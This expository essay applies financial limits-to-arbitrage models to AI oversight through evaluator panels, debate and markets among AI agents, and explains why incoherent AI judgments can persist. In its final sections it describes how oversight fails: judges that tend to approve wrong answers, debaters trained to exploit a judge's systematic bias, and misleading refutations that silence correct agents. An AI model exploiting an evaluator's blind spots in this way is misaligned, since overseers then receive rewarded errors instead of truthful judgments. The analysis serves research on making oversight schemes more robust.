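# Why incoherent judgments can persist in ensembles of AI evaluators and debaters

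## Coherent judgments and the argument that rivals will enforce them

Developers increasingly use AI systems to check the output of other AI systems. A language model may grade another model's answers, rank them, or estimate how likely they are to be right, and researchers call a model in this role an evaluator or a judge. Evaluators make mistakes and contradict themselves, for instance by giving two related questions probabilities that cannot both be right. Several schemes therefore let AI systems correct one another by having a group of evaluators vote, two systems argue in front of a judge, or many systems bet against each other. The reasoning behind these schemes resembles an old argument about financial markets. When the prices of two related claims are inconsistent, a trader can buy the cheap claim, sell the expensive one and make a guaranteed profit, and such trades push the prices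 back into line.

### Coherence for probabilities and for preferences

A set of probability judgments is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Someone who gives 51% to rain tomorrow and 51% to no rain is incoherent, because the two must add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the same figures to show how such a person can lose money. The person should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes in $1.02 and pays out $1, whether or not it rains. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, made at a person's own stated probabilities, that guarantees that person a loss.

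By the theorem named after Bruno de Finetti, judgments are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for a finite collection of events: no combination of bets at the stated probabilities loses in every possible outcome if and only if those probabilities extend to a proper probability measure over everything one can build from the events with "and", "or" and "not". Anyone can check whether such a losing combination exists without waiting to see which events occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kemeny and Lehman with independently proving, in 1955, the half of the theorem that shows coherent bettors are safe from every Dutch book.

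Preferences are coherent when they contain no cycles. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. A seller can exploit this cycle with what philosophers call a money pump. The drinker starts with one lump, swaps it for three, swaps three for two, and then pays a cent to go from two back to one. The drinker now has the original cup and one cent less, and the seller can start again.

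The simple pump only catches a drinker who considers each swap alone. A drinker who knows all the offers in advance sees that the second swap leads to the paid one, refuses it, and keeps the three lumps for free. Gustafsson's reply is to change the order of the offers. The seller first offers to end the trading for a cent, leaving the drinker with the one-lump cup. If the drinker refuses, the seller offers two lumps, and if the drinker refuses again, three. The drinker can work backwards from the last offer, where they would take three lumps over one. At the offer before it, they would therefore be choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. Refusing to pay now means ending up with two lumps, and the drinker prefers one lump even after losing a cent, so they pay. An inconsistent agent with foresight can still be exploited, but the exploiter has to design the offers with some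 care.

Andrews pairs de Finetti's theorem with a counterpart for preferences, a result by the economist Sydney Afriat about shoppers who choose bundles of goods at varying prices. Some utility function explains all of a shopper's choices if and only if they satisfy a condition that rules out exploitable cycles of this kind.

### How incoherent a set of judgments is

Real judgments are rarely perfectly coherent, so measuring how incoherent they are is more useful than a yes or no. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked, which they call the arbitrage profit. In one of their examples, a language model estimated probabilities for a stock's return the next day. It gave 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation (a measure of the stock's usual daily swing), 0.3833 to a rise of less than one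 standard deviation, and 0.8167 to the return landing in either range. The ranges do not overlap, so the third figure should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 too high.

A bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the two separate ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit on the combined range, for 0.2722. If the return lands in either range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one bet and pays out the same amount on the bet sold. If it lands outside both, no bet pays out. The bettor keeps about 0.011 in every case. The stakes are thirds because the measure caps their total size at one unit; without a cap, the bettor could increase the profit without limit by betting more.

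In symbols, let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and $b_i$ the stake on it, negative for a bet against. Let $M_{ij}$ equal 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{arbitrage profit} \;=\; \max_{\sum_i |b_i|\,\le\, 1}\;\; \min_{j}\;\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's net gain in one outcome. The minimum over outcomes is the worst-case gain, and the maximum over stakes is the largest such gain the bettor can secure. A computer can solve this as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, if the list of outcomes is not too long.

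The same number is also the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest difference on any single event. In the stock example, the nearest coherent figures are about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, each 0.011 from the model's figure. The two quantities agree because a bettor who believes any given coherent set would put the whole stake on the event where the model's figure is furthest off, and would expect to earn exactly that difference. The nearest coherent set makes this expected gain as small as possible, and by the minimax theorem of game theory, that smallest gain is the most a bettor can guarantee. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, credits the result to older work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

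The measure needs no answer key, so overseers can apply it to questions whose answers nobody knows yet. But the result depends on which questions they ask. Adding an event can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so a low score on a short list of questions is only weak evidence that the score would be low on a longer one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how widely coherence should be required. Two evaluators can each be coherent and still contradict each other. If one gives a claim 0.6 and the other 0.5, a bettor can buy a bet on the claim from the second, sell it to the first and keep the difference. Dragonevskiy applies this "law of one price" to a single model that receives the same question in different wordings, and treats any difference as a fault. Andrews is more cautious and recommends testing within one fixed role, because it is not clear that a model should give consistent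 answers across different roles. For a group of evaluators whose outputs feed into one verdict, the stricter standard seems right, since the verdict must be a single figure.

Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, because the judgments all fit a single probability distribution, though an absurd one. Andrews also notes that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational decision and still have terrible beliefs and goals. But correcting incoherence can improve accuracy. Dragonevskiy, extending a result by Predd and colleagues, shows that moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set (by straight-line distance) improves its Brier score, the usual squared-error measure of forecasts, in every possible outcome.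 The improvement may be small and leave the larger error in place. In the three-event stock example, it is about 0.0004 in total squared error.

### Panels, debates and markets

A panel combines the judgments of several evaluators by voting or averaging, without having them argue. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with a group of smaller models from different developers. In a medical study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the researchers needed more than 10,000 diagnostic scores, too many for their human experts to produce, so they had three models score each output independently and took the mean. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the appeal of panels to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently,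 the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When independent voters are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 78% of the time, and among nine about 90%.

How a panel combines its judgments also affects coherence. An average of coherent probabilities for the same events is coherent, but majority voting on preferences can produce a cycle even when every judge's ranking is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three answers as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

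In a debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim before a judge, whose verdict sets their reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to survey every consideration, because each agent has a reason to raise the one that hurts the other most. The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, which describes work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI in 2019, adds a form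 of cross-examination, the debate rule that comes closest to a Dutch book. A debater may question separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate, and then show the judge where their answers conflict.

Market-based aggregation combines agents' judgments through bets or trades and reads the resulting price as a probability. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which ten agents start with $100 each and trade in random order over three rounds per question. An agent buys the answer it favours only if its confidence in that answer is higher than the current price, and it spends more when the gap is wider. Agents keep their winnings from question to question, so those with a good record gain influence over later prices.

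Agents in such a market need somebody to trade with, so the sponsor provides a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it with each trade, at a bounded loss to the sponsor. The usual design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). With the settings that Begin and colleagues used, a market on a two-answer question opens at 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar. An agent who buys 50 tickets pays about $28 and moves the price to 62 cents. The next buyer starts from that higher price, so raising it further costs progressively more. The sponsor can lose at most about $69, however the agents trade.

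### From free profit to self-correction

The argument that rivals will enforce coherence starts from de Finetti's theorem that an incoherent set of prices allows a sure profit. A trader who sees this profit will take it, and the trades will raise the price that was too low and lower the one that was too high. Trading stops when no sure profit is left, at which point the prices are coherent. Such trading would be useful at racetracks, where money bet on a horse to win does not directly change the odds on the same horse to finish in the top two, because the track handles the two kinds of bet separately (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*). The paper also reports a remedy from Hanson for large families of related bets, which is to run several market makers on overlapping sets of events and let traders bring their prices into line through arbitrage.

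The analogy replaces the trader with a corrector, meaning any agent in an oversight scheme that could expose another agent's inconsistency or bet against it. The analogy is nearly literal in a market among AI agents. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) describes market incentives as a path to AI systems that correct themselves without outside enforcement. In a debate, the corrector points out the contradiction and wins the judge's verdict, and training on such verdicts should make contradictions rarer. The analogy fits panels least well, because no member gains anything by exposing another's inconsistency. A mistaken evaluator can only be outvoted or have its score diluted in the average.

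De Finetti's theorem establishes only the first step of this argument, that a profitable set of bets exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the loss becomes real only if somebody places the bets and settles them. An incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. Free profit is an idealisation in finance too. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) notes that real arbitrage almost always needs capital and is typically risky, unlike the textbook version, which involves neither capital nor risk. Five further conditions must hold for an inconsistency to disappear.

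1. Someone must notice it. The three stock probabilities came from three separate sessions, and each looks reasonable until somebody puts them side by side. In harder cases, spotting the contradiction may require knowing a complicated logical truth.

2. The one who notices must be able to act on it. A market has to accept bets on all the events involved, in both directions. A debate has to leave room for the objection, and the judge has to be able to follow it.

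3. The corrector must survive until settlement, the moment at which the true answer becomes known and the bets pay out. A Dutch book wins in every outcome, but the money arrives at the end, and a trader who has to close the position early may take a loss on it.

4. The reward must be large enough. In the stock example a bettor earns about one cent per dollar staked. If finding and placing the bets costs two cents, the inconsistency stays.

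5. The corrector must not share the error. A second model that would also answer 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 finds each of the three prices fair and has no reason to trade, and Kohli's results suggest that AI judges do make many of the same mistakes. If the shared mistake happens to be coherent, there is no sure profit for anyone to find, however many correctors look for it.

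## Models of why traders leave mispricing in place

A trader may not have enough money to hold a Dutch book until settlement. Economists call traders who bet against mispricings "arbitrageurs". "Limits to arbitrage" are the costs, risks and constraints that stop arbitrageurs from removing a mispricing they know about.

Shleifer and Vishny illustrate the problem with two imaginary futures contracts, agreements to deliver something later at a price fixed now. Both cover the same German government bonds on the same delivery date, but the price is 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is sure to make 5,000 marks by the delivery date, but must deposit 6,500 marks to open the two positions. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, the Frankfurt exchange demands another 5,000 marks immediately. The final profit is as certain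 as before, but an arbitrageur who cannot find the money has to close the trade at a loss.

### Investors who withdraw money after a loss

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, arbitrageurs trade with other people's money. The model has three dates and one unit of a single asset. The asset is worth $V$, which the arbitrageurs know and their investors do not. The other traders are noise traders, whose demand does not follow from the asset's value. In this model they are too pessimistic, and at date $t$ they spend $V - S_t$ on the asset in total, where $S_t$ is the size of their pessimism. At date 3 they learn $V$ too and the price settles there, so anyone who buys below $V$ and can wait makes a certain profit. The arbitrageurs start with funds $F_1$ and spend $D_1$ of them at date 1.

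At date 2 the pessimism either disappears, and the price returns to $V$, or deepens to $S_2 > S_1$. If it deepens, the arbitrageurs spend all the money they have left, $F_2$, because the gain from date 2 to date 3 is now certain. As there is one unit of the asset, its price equals the total amount that everyone spends on it:

$$p_1 = V - S_1 + D_1, \qquad p_2 = V - S_2 + F_2.$$

How much the arbitrageurs have left depends on their investors, who do not understand the strategy and judge it by its results:

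$$F_2 = F_1 - a\,D_1\left(1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}\right).$$

The loss on the trade is $D_1(1 - p_2/p_1)$. If $a = 1$, the arbitrageurs lose only that amount. If $a$ is larger, investors also withdraw $a - 1$ for every unit lost.

Suppose $V = 1$, $S_1 = 0.3$, $S_2 = 0.4$ and $F_1 = 0.2$, and the arbitrageurs invest everything at date 1, so $D_1 = 0.2$. The price at date 1 is then 0.9. If pessimism deepens, the outcome at date 2 depends on $a$ as follows.

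| $a$ | Trading loss | Withdrawals | Funds left, $F_2$ | Price, $p_2$ | Certain gain to date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.600 | 67% |

At $a = 3$ the arbitrageurs have no money left, so the price is what the noise traders would have paid without them. (Shleifer and Vishny's own condition for a complete exit, $aF_1 > p_1$, holds here only when $a$ is above 4.5, but the equation for $F_2$ gives zero at $a = 3$.) Buying at this price would bring a certain gain of 67%, but the only traders who know this have no money to invest.

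A lower price means bigger losses for the arbitrageurs, so their investors withdraw more money, the arbitrageurs can buy less, and the price falls further. When the arbitrageurs are fully invested, each extra unit of pessimism at date 2 lowers the price by $1/(1 - aF_1/p_1)$ units, which is about 1.4 when $a = 1.2$ and 1.8 when $a = 2$. Whenever $a$ is above 1, fully invested arbitrageurs sell part of their holding after the price drops. At $a = 1.2$, their share of the asset falls from 22.2% at date 1, when it offers a certain gain of 11%, to 21.4% at date 2, when it offers 31%.

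Arbitrageurs who anticipate this may hold back some cash. With $a = 1.2$, they invest everything only if the probability of deeper pessimism is below about 0.35. At a probability of 0.5, they invest 0.174 of their 0.2, which lowers the date-1 price to 0.874 but leaves them better able to buy at date 2, when the price falls to 0.777. With $a = 3$, they invest everything only if the probability is below about one in six, so the total collapse in the last row requires a shock that the arbitrageurs thought fairly unlikely.

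The investors in the model are acting rationally when they take money away from a manager after a loss, even though the manager's opportunities have just improved. They cannot tell whether bad luck or a bad manager caused the loss, and the more managers differ in ability, the more a loss should count against them. Shleifer and Vishny accept that enough arbitrageurs with their own money would undo the effect by stepping in when the others have to sell. But they argue that such markets are specialised, that after a large shock most of the people who understand one are already fully invested, and that outsiders lack the reputation to raise money for it. This seems plausible for an obscure trade and much less so for a famous one, and they concede that well-understood anomalies should not last.

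A higher $a$ does not always make prices worse. If prices recover in stages, investors who chase past results give arbitrageurs more money after the first partial recovery, which speeds up the rest of the recovery. Shleifer and Vishny draw no general conclusion about how $a$ affects efficiency. Their firm result is about extreme cases, where arbitrageurs have already invested everything when the mispricing gets worse.

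### Risk that the noise traders create

Mispricing can persist even if no investor withdraws anything. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, compare two assets that pay the same fixed dividend $r$ for ever. The price of the first is always 1, because anyone can turn it into consumption goods, or back again, at that rate. The second exists in a fixed quantity, so its price depends on demand. Every trader lives for two periods, buying when young and selling when old. A share $\mu$ of them are noise traders, who misjudge the next period's price by a random amount $\rho_t$ with mean $\rho^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The others are rational, and all of them dislike risk to a degree $\gamma$. The second asset's price is then

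$$p_t = 1 + \frac{\mu(\rho_t - \rho^*)}{1+r} + \frac{\mu\rho^*}{r} - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2}.$$

The first fraction is the effect of the noise traders' current mood relative to their usual one. The second is the effect of their average optimism. The last is a discount for risk. Buyers want compensation because they have to sell the asset next period, when noise traders may be more pessimistic. The discount remains even if noise traders are right on average.

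If $r$ is 5%, half the traders are noise traders with $\rho^* = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and $\gamma = 1$, the average price is about 0.91. Rational traders won't pay more, even though they know the asset pays the same dividends as the one that costs 1. The dividends carry no risk, so the risk that keeps the price down comes entirely from the noise traders.

De Long and colleagues find that moderately optimistic noise traders can earn higher average returns than rational traders, because they hold more of the asset whose price is low. This bears on Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that traders who push prices away from value must on average buy high and sell low, and so lose money. But De Long and colleagues caution that the noise traders' wealth also varies more, so most of them could end up poor while a few become very rich. And if newcomers choose strategies by past risk-adjusted returns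 instead of raw returns, the noise traders' share of the market shrinks towards zero.

The model requires traders to have short horizons. A trader who lived forever could buy the cheap asset, sell the other one short, use the dividends from the first to cover those owed on the second, and never need to close the position. Even one such trader could push the price to 1. Traders with long but finite lives also bet more heavily than short-lived ones, since they collect more dividends and have more chances to sell at a good price. The noise traders' errors must also be correlated across assets. Otherwise, arbitrageurs could spread their money over many small bets and the risks would mostly cancel.

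A known settlement date would remove the problem in this model, because with no other source of risk both sides would want to make unlimited bets before that date. In the Shleifer-Vishny model, the price is certain to equal the asset's true value at date 3, but the mispricing survives until then because arbitrageurs have limited money.

### Waiting for other arbitrageurs

In both of these models, the arbitrageur fears that the mispricing will grow. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) instead keeps its size fixed and assumes that the arbitrageurs together have ample money to correct it. No one arbitrageur can do so alone, because the price moves only when a large enough fraction of them have traded. They learn about the mispricing one after another, and nobody knows how early or late they are. Holding the position costs money for as long as it is open,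 so each arbitrageur would like to trade just before the correction. Abreu and Brunnermeier use the term "synchronization risk" for the uncertainty about when the others will act.

In an invented example of how the waiting arises, the mispricing is 10% of the price, and holding a position against it costs 1% a week. News of the mispricing reaches arbitrageurs at an even rate over 30 weeks, and they have almost no prior idea of when it began. At the outset, half of them must trade to correct the price. This fraction falls steadily to zero over 60 weeks as other traders stop believing in the wrong price. Abreu and Brunnermeier's formulas then give an equilibrium in which each arbitrageur waits ten weeks after hearing the news. The price corrects after 20 weeks, when a third of the arbitrageurs have traded and a third is all that is needed.

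An arbitrageur who has just heard the news knows only that the correction will come within the next 20 weeks. The chance that it comes in the next week is about one in 20, so holding the position for that week has an expected gain of 0.5% and costs 1%. If the price still hasn't corrected ten weeks later, the correction must come within the next ten weeks. The chance per week is now one in ten, so the expected gain matches the cost and the arbitrageur trades. The price would have corrected after 12 weeks if all the arbitrageurs had traded as soon as they heard, but none of them gains by trading early while the others wait.

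Arbitrageurs can keep waiting in this model because the mispricing never becomes common knowledge. Common knowledge requires that everyone knows of the mispricing, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, but here even the last arbitrageur to hear the news cannot rule out being the first. If the mispricing were common knowledge, the waiting would end, because everyone knows that the price will correct eventually and each would try to trade a little before the others.

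Larger mispricings correct sooner, because arbitrageurs lose more by missing the correction. In the example, they stop waiting altogether when the mispricing reaches 12%. The result changes if the mispricing grows while they wait. In separate work on bubbles, Abreu and Brunnermeier describe rational arbitrageurs who know the market will eventually collapse but prefer to ride the bubble in the meantime.

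In the model, arbitrageurs also have a reason to neglect good information. A trader who acts on a fact that nobody else uses pays the holding cost with little chance that the price will correct. Traders may therefore concentrate on the news that others are following, even when they know that something else matters more.

An arbitrageur could try to correct a mispricing by announcing it, but Abreu and Brunnermeier doubt that others would believe the announcement, since anyone who already holds a position would like to move the price, whether or not they know anything. Their doubt may be too general. Ljungqvist and Qian's *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* reports that arbitrageurs with little money of their own have profitably corrected overpriced shares by investigating the companies at considerable expense and credibly revealing what they found. An arbitrageur who can show evidence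 may therefore not need a large fund or a coordinated group.

### The cost of selling short

*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a survey of the theory, groups the arbitrageur's costs under risk, short-selling, limits on borrowing, and limits on capital from investors. Short-selling costs differ from the rest because they mostly let overpricing persist. To bet against an overpriced share, a trader borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. The lender charges a fee and may ask for the share back at a bad moment, and the trader must leave money in an account that earns little or no interest.

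If both rain tickets from the previous section cost 51 cents, the Dutch book requires selling the pair, so a trader who can only buy can't profit from it. If both cost 49 cents, the trader can buy the pair for 98 cents and receive a dollar. A ban on selling therefore allows prices that add up to more than a dollar to persist, while traders can still correct prices that add up to less. Short-selling costs have a milder version of the same effect. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, overpricing lasts longer than underpricing when short positions cost more than long ones. Correcting underpricing can also involve these costs, because a careful buyer of an underpriced asset often sells a similar one short as a hedge.

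Traders' decisions also depend on whether they pay a cost once or continuously. If buying and selling costs 2% in total, no one will trade against a mispricing smaller than 2%, however soon it will end. If borrowing a share costs 1% a month, a 5% mispricing is worth trading against when the correction is two months away, but not when it is eight months away.

### Arbitrageurs who keep their ideas secret

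In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors withdraw their money because they cannot understand what the arbitrageur is doing. The arbitrageur could seek money from those who can, such as banks and other funds, and by the 2010s these had so much money that a general shortage of informed capital seemed implausible. In two more recent models, capital is plentiful, but arbitrageurs choose to remain short of it because explaining a trade reveals the idea.

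In *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, Makarov and Plantin (2012) assume that there are at least as many arbitrageurs as opportunities and that each arbitrageur can hold one position at a time. An arbitrageur who finds a second opportunity can sell a position at a profit to someone with spare funds, but must first explain the position to the buyer. The buyer then knows how to find similar opportunities and becomes a competitor.

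Makarov and Plantin's formulas for two opportunities show what the original arbitrageur stands to lose by sharing the method. With a discount rate of 5% a year and opportunities that take on average two years to find and another two to pay off, an arbitrageur who works alone can expect 0.72 times the value of having one opportunity always in use. If two arbitrageurs know the method and share what they find, each can expect 0.65. Together they earn almost 80% more than the one alone, but the original arbitrageur is about 10% worse off. The price of the position may make up for this, though the buyer will not pay much because they have just learned how to look for other opportunities. Makarov and Plantin find that the arbitrageur does better to keep the method secret when opportunities take a moderate time to pay off, and that this middle range is wider when opportunities are easier to find.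 An idea that works only once is worth sharing because doing so creates no future competition.

Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, study a bank that can either lend to an arbitrageur or steal the idea. No court can tell afterwards whose idea it was, so the arbitrageur's only protection is the bank's wish to keep its reputation and hear about future ideas. The value of those future ideas depends on their average profitability, while the temptation to steal depends on the profitability of the current one. In the model, the profit available to an unconstrained trader rises with the square of the mispricing, so above some size the bank gains more by stealing the idea than by keeping its reputation. Arbitrageurs therefore keep their best ideas to themselves and trade on them with too little money. Contracts that tie payment to results reduce the problem,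 but they also make the relationship with the bank less valuable, so their overall effect is unclear.

### Securing money in advance

An arbitrageur might arrange beforehand to stop investors from withdrawing at the worst moment. *Overcoming limits of arbitrage* (Hombert and Thesmar, 2014) adds this choice to the Shleifer-Vishny model. Funds decide at date 1 how strongly withdrawals will respond to losses, and accept lower fees in return for a weaker response. In the worked example, complete protection ($a = 1$) would raise the date-2 price from 0.60 to 0.77 for arbitrageurs who would otherwise have faced $a = 3$. Shleifer and Vishny had considered such restrictions and thought them uncommon, because investors do not want to be stuck with a bad manager. Hombert and Thesmar point out that hedge-fund investors often accept them, typically agreeing not to withdraw their money for a year.

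Funds that expect more volatile returns have more reason to choose protection against withdrawals. Hombert and Thesmar therefore predict that protected funds have more volatile returns and recover more strongly after a bad year, and that protection makes no difference after a good year. They find all three patterns in hedge-fund data, measuring protection both by contractual limits on withdrawals and by how withdrawals actually respond to poor results. The evidence supports Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism as much as it qualifies it, since protection would not matter if withdrawals did no harm. Protection also does not restore correct prices in the model. When noise traders become more pessimistic, funds choose more protection, but the price still falls further.

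In an earlier version of *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, Hombert and Thesmar find that only some arbitrageurs get funding under all conditions, while others get it only when information about the asset is good.

Lost capital can also come back without any such arrangement. Gromb and Vayanos's *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* models arbitrageurs who must put up collateral, so a loss forces them to cut their positions. The price gaps then widen, which makes the remaining positions more profitable, and the profits gradually rebuild the arbitrageurs' capital. In this model, the mispricing that follows a shock ends by itself. This does little for an arbitrageur who has lost everything, as in the last row of the table, but it suggests that the market recovers from less extreme losses.

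### Predictions that separate the models

The models differ most clearly on large mispricings. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, large mispricings disappear soonest. In Kondo and Papanikolaou's, the large ones attract too little money, and in Shleifer and Vishny's, arbitrageurs are weakest when a mispricing has just become extreme. A record of how long mispricings of different sizes last would therefore help distinguish between the models, though a researcher would also have to know whether the arbitrageurs had taken losses along the way.

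Risk deters arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model and in that of De Long and colleagues. Kondo and Papanikolaou find that it can help, because a bank that can rescue an arbitrageur in trouble has a more valuable relationship to protect. The models also differ on wealth. Giving arbitrageurs more money helps in the models where losses drain capital, but in Kondo and Papanikolaou's it can make the hold-up problem worse, because richer arbitrageurs need the bank less and the bank then has less reason to behave well.

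The models also differ in how the time a trade takes to pay off affects the outcome. In Gromb and Vayanos's (2017) model, trades that take longer to pay off earn larger premiums, and this effect is stronger when the assets are more volatile. In Makarov and Plantin's model, secrecy is a problem when the payoff time is intermediate, but not when it is very short or very long.

If mispricings persist because trading against them is risky, they should be larger among shares whose prices move a lot for company-specific reasons, since a specialised arbitrageur cannot hedge those movements. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The Limits of the Limits of Arbitrage*, sorted shares by the size of these movements and compared the strength of several well-known anomalies across the groups. They found strong support for the theory among anomalies that involve overpriced shares, but none among those that involve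 underpriced shares, such as the high returns on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts.

This fits poorly with the formal Shleifer-Vishny model, in which the noise traders are pessimists and the asset is too cheap. It fits better with short-selling costs, or with a combination of the two, since volatile shares are especially risky to sell short. Shleifer and Vishny themselves expected volatile shares to stay overpriced for that reason. The high returns on cheap shares need another explanation. They may be a fair reward for risk rather than a mispricing.

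## Which of these limits apply to AI evaluators and debaters

The finance models describe traders who have money, investors and positions to close. AI evaluators and debaters have none of these unless a designer provides them. Some limits to arbitrage still have a close counterpart in AI oversight, but others have almost none.

| Limit in finance | Panel | Debate | Market among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
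| Losses drain capital | Voting weight, if it depends on past results | Computing budget, speaking time, the judge's trust | Each agent's money |
| Noise traders move the price | Biased members | The judge | Other agents |
| Settlement comes late | The truth may never arrive | The verdict comes on time, but the truth may not | Bets need a known answer |
| Short-selling is costly | Members approve too easily | The judge approves too easily | Rules may restrict bets against a claim |
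| No trader can correct the price alone | One member cannot outvote a majority | No counterpart with one debater per side | Small budgets |
| Traders keep ideas secret | No counterpart | Little reason to, since one debate rarely affects the next | Possible if agents keep their winnings |

### What takes the place of capital

AI agents in a market still need money to correct prices. Agents that keep their winnings from question to question, as in the market that Begin and colleagues tested, lose influence when they lose bets. They usually hold each bet until the answer is known, so they don't face the margin calls that can ruin an arbitrageur. But a well-judged bet can still lose through bad luck, which leaves the agent with less money to correct the next price. A designer who also cuts the budgets of agents with poor records acts like the investors in the Shleifer-Vishny model, who withdraw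 money after losses.

A debater has no money to lose, but its speaking time and computation are limited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words to keep human judges attentive, so an objection that takes 500 words to explain would not fit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) suggests that the judge's attention need not be a tight limit. It counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and finds that few are enough even for complex questions. The count excludes the debaters' work in finding the right objection.

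Finding incoherence can take a lot of computation. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete, which means that all known methods can take impossibly long on large sets. Checking groups of two or three claims remains manageable. A corrector with limited compute can therefore find a contradiction between a claim and its negation, but may miss one that appears only when twenty claims are combined.

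A corrector may also need resources to defend a correct objection. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) study a scheme in which AI agents take turns supplying information, and a human evaluator pays each agent at the end according to how much it improved the decision. In their example, the evaluator chooses between two options, and the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one. An agent could cheaply point to the right option, but another agent could cheaply give a misleading refutation, which would cost 100 to answer. The first agent therefore says nothing, and the evaluator chooses wrongly. With enough money, the arbitrageur in London and Frankfurt could have met the margin call and made a profit, but here even an agent with unlimited funds would stay silent, because the defence costs more than the correction is worth.

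Debaters can also "lose capital" more slowly, through training. If a judge repeatedly rejects correct objections of some kind, training on those verdicts should make the debater less likely to raise such objections again.

### The judge as noise trader

In the model of De Long and colleagues, rational traders hold back because they will have to sell to people whose opinions may have become even more mistaken. Debaters always depend on other people's opinions in this way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes debate as a game in which human judgment at the end determines both debaters' rewards. A trader who disagrees with the crowd can sometimes wait for settlement, but a debater has to persuade the judge by the end of the debate and gains nothing if the truth comes out afterwards.

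The analogy is weaker for risk. Traders in that model dislike risk, so unpredictable opinions are enough to deter them. But training usually rewards a debater for its average result, and a judge who makes random mistakes but is right 60% of the time still rewards the truth on average. Systematic bias should do more damage than random error, because a judge who is wrong 60% of the time on a certain kind of question rewards the error, and training will teach debaters to exploit it.

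Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose for some judges after a debate and fell for others. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although a fall of that size could be chance (p = 0.068). *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

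Judges may also err more in one direction, much as short-selling costs mostly protect overpriced shares. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge decides whether to accept a model's proposed answer. In 14 of 20 experimental conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers. Errors were more evenly split for the weakest pairing of models. These figures suggest that objecting to a bad answer is often harder than defending it, though they do not directly measure the chance that a correct objection fails.

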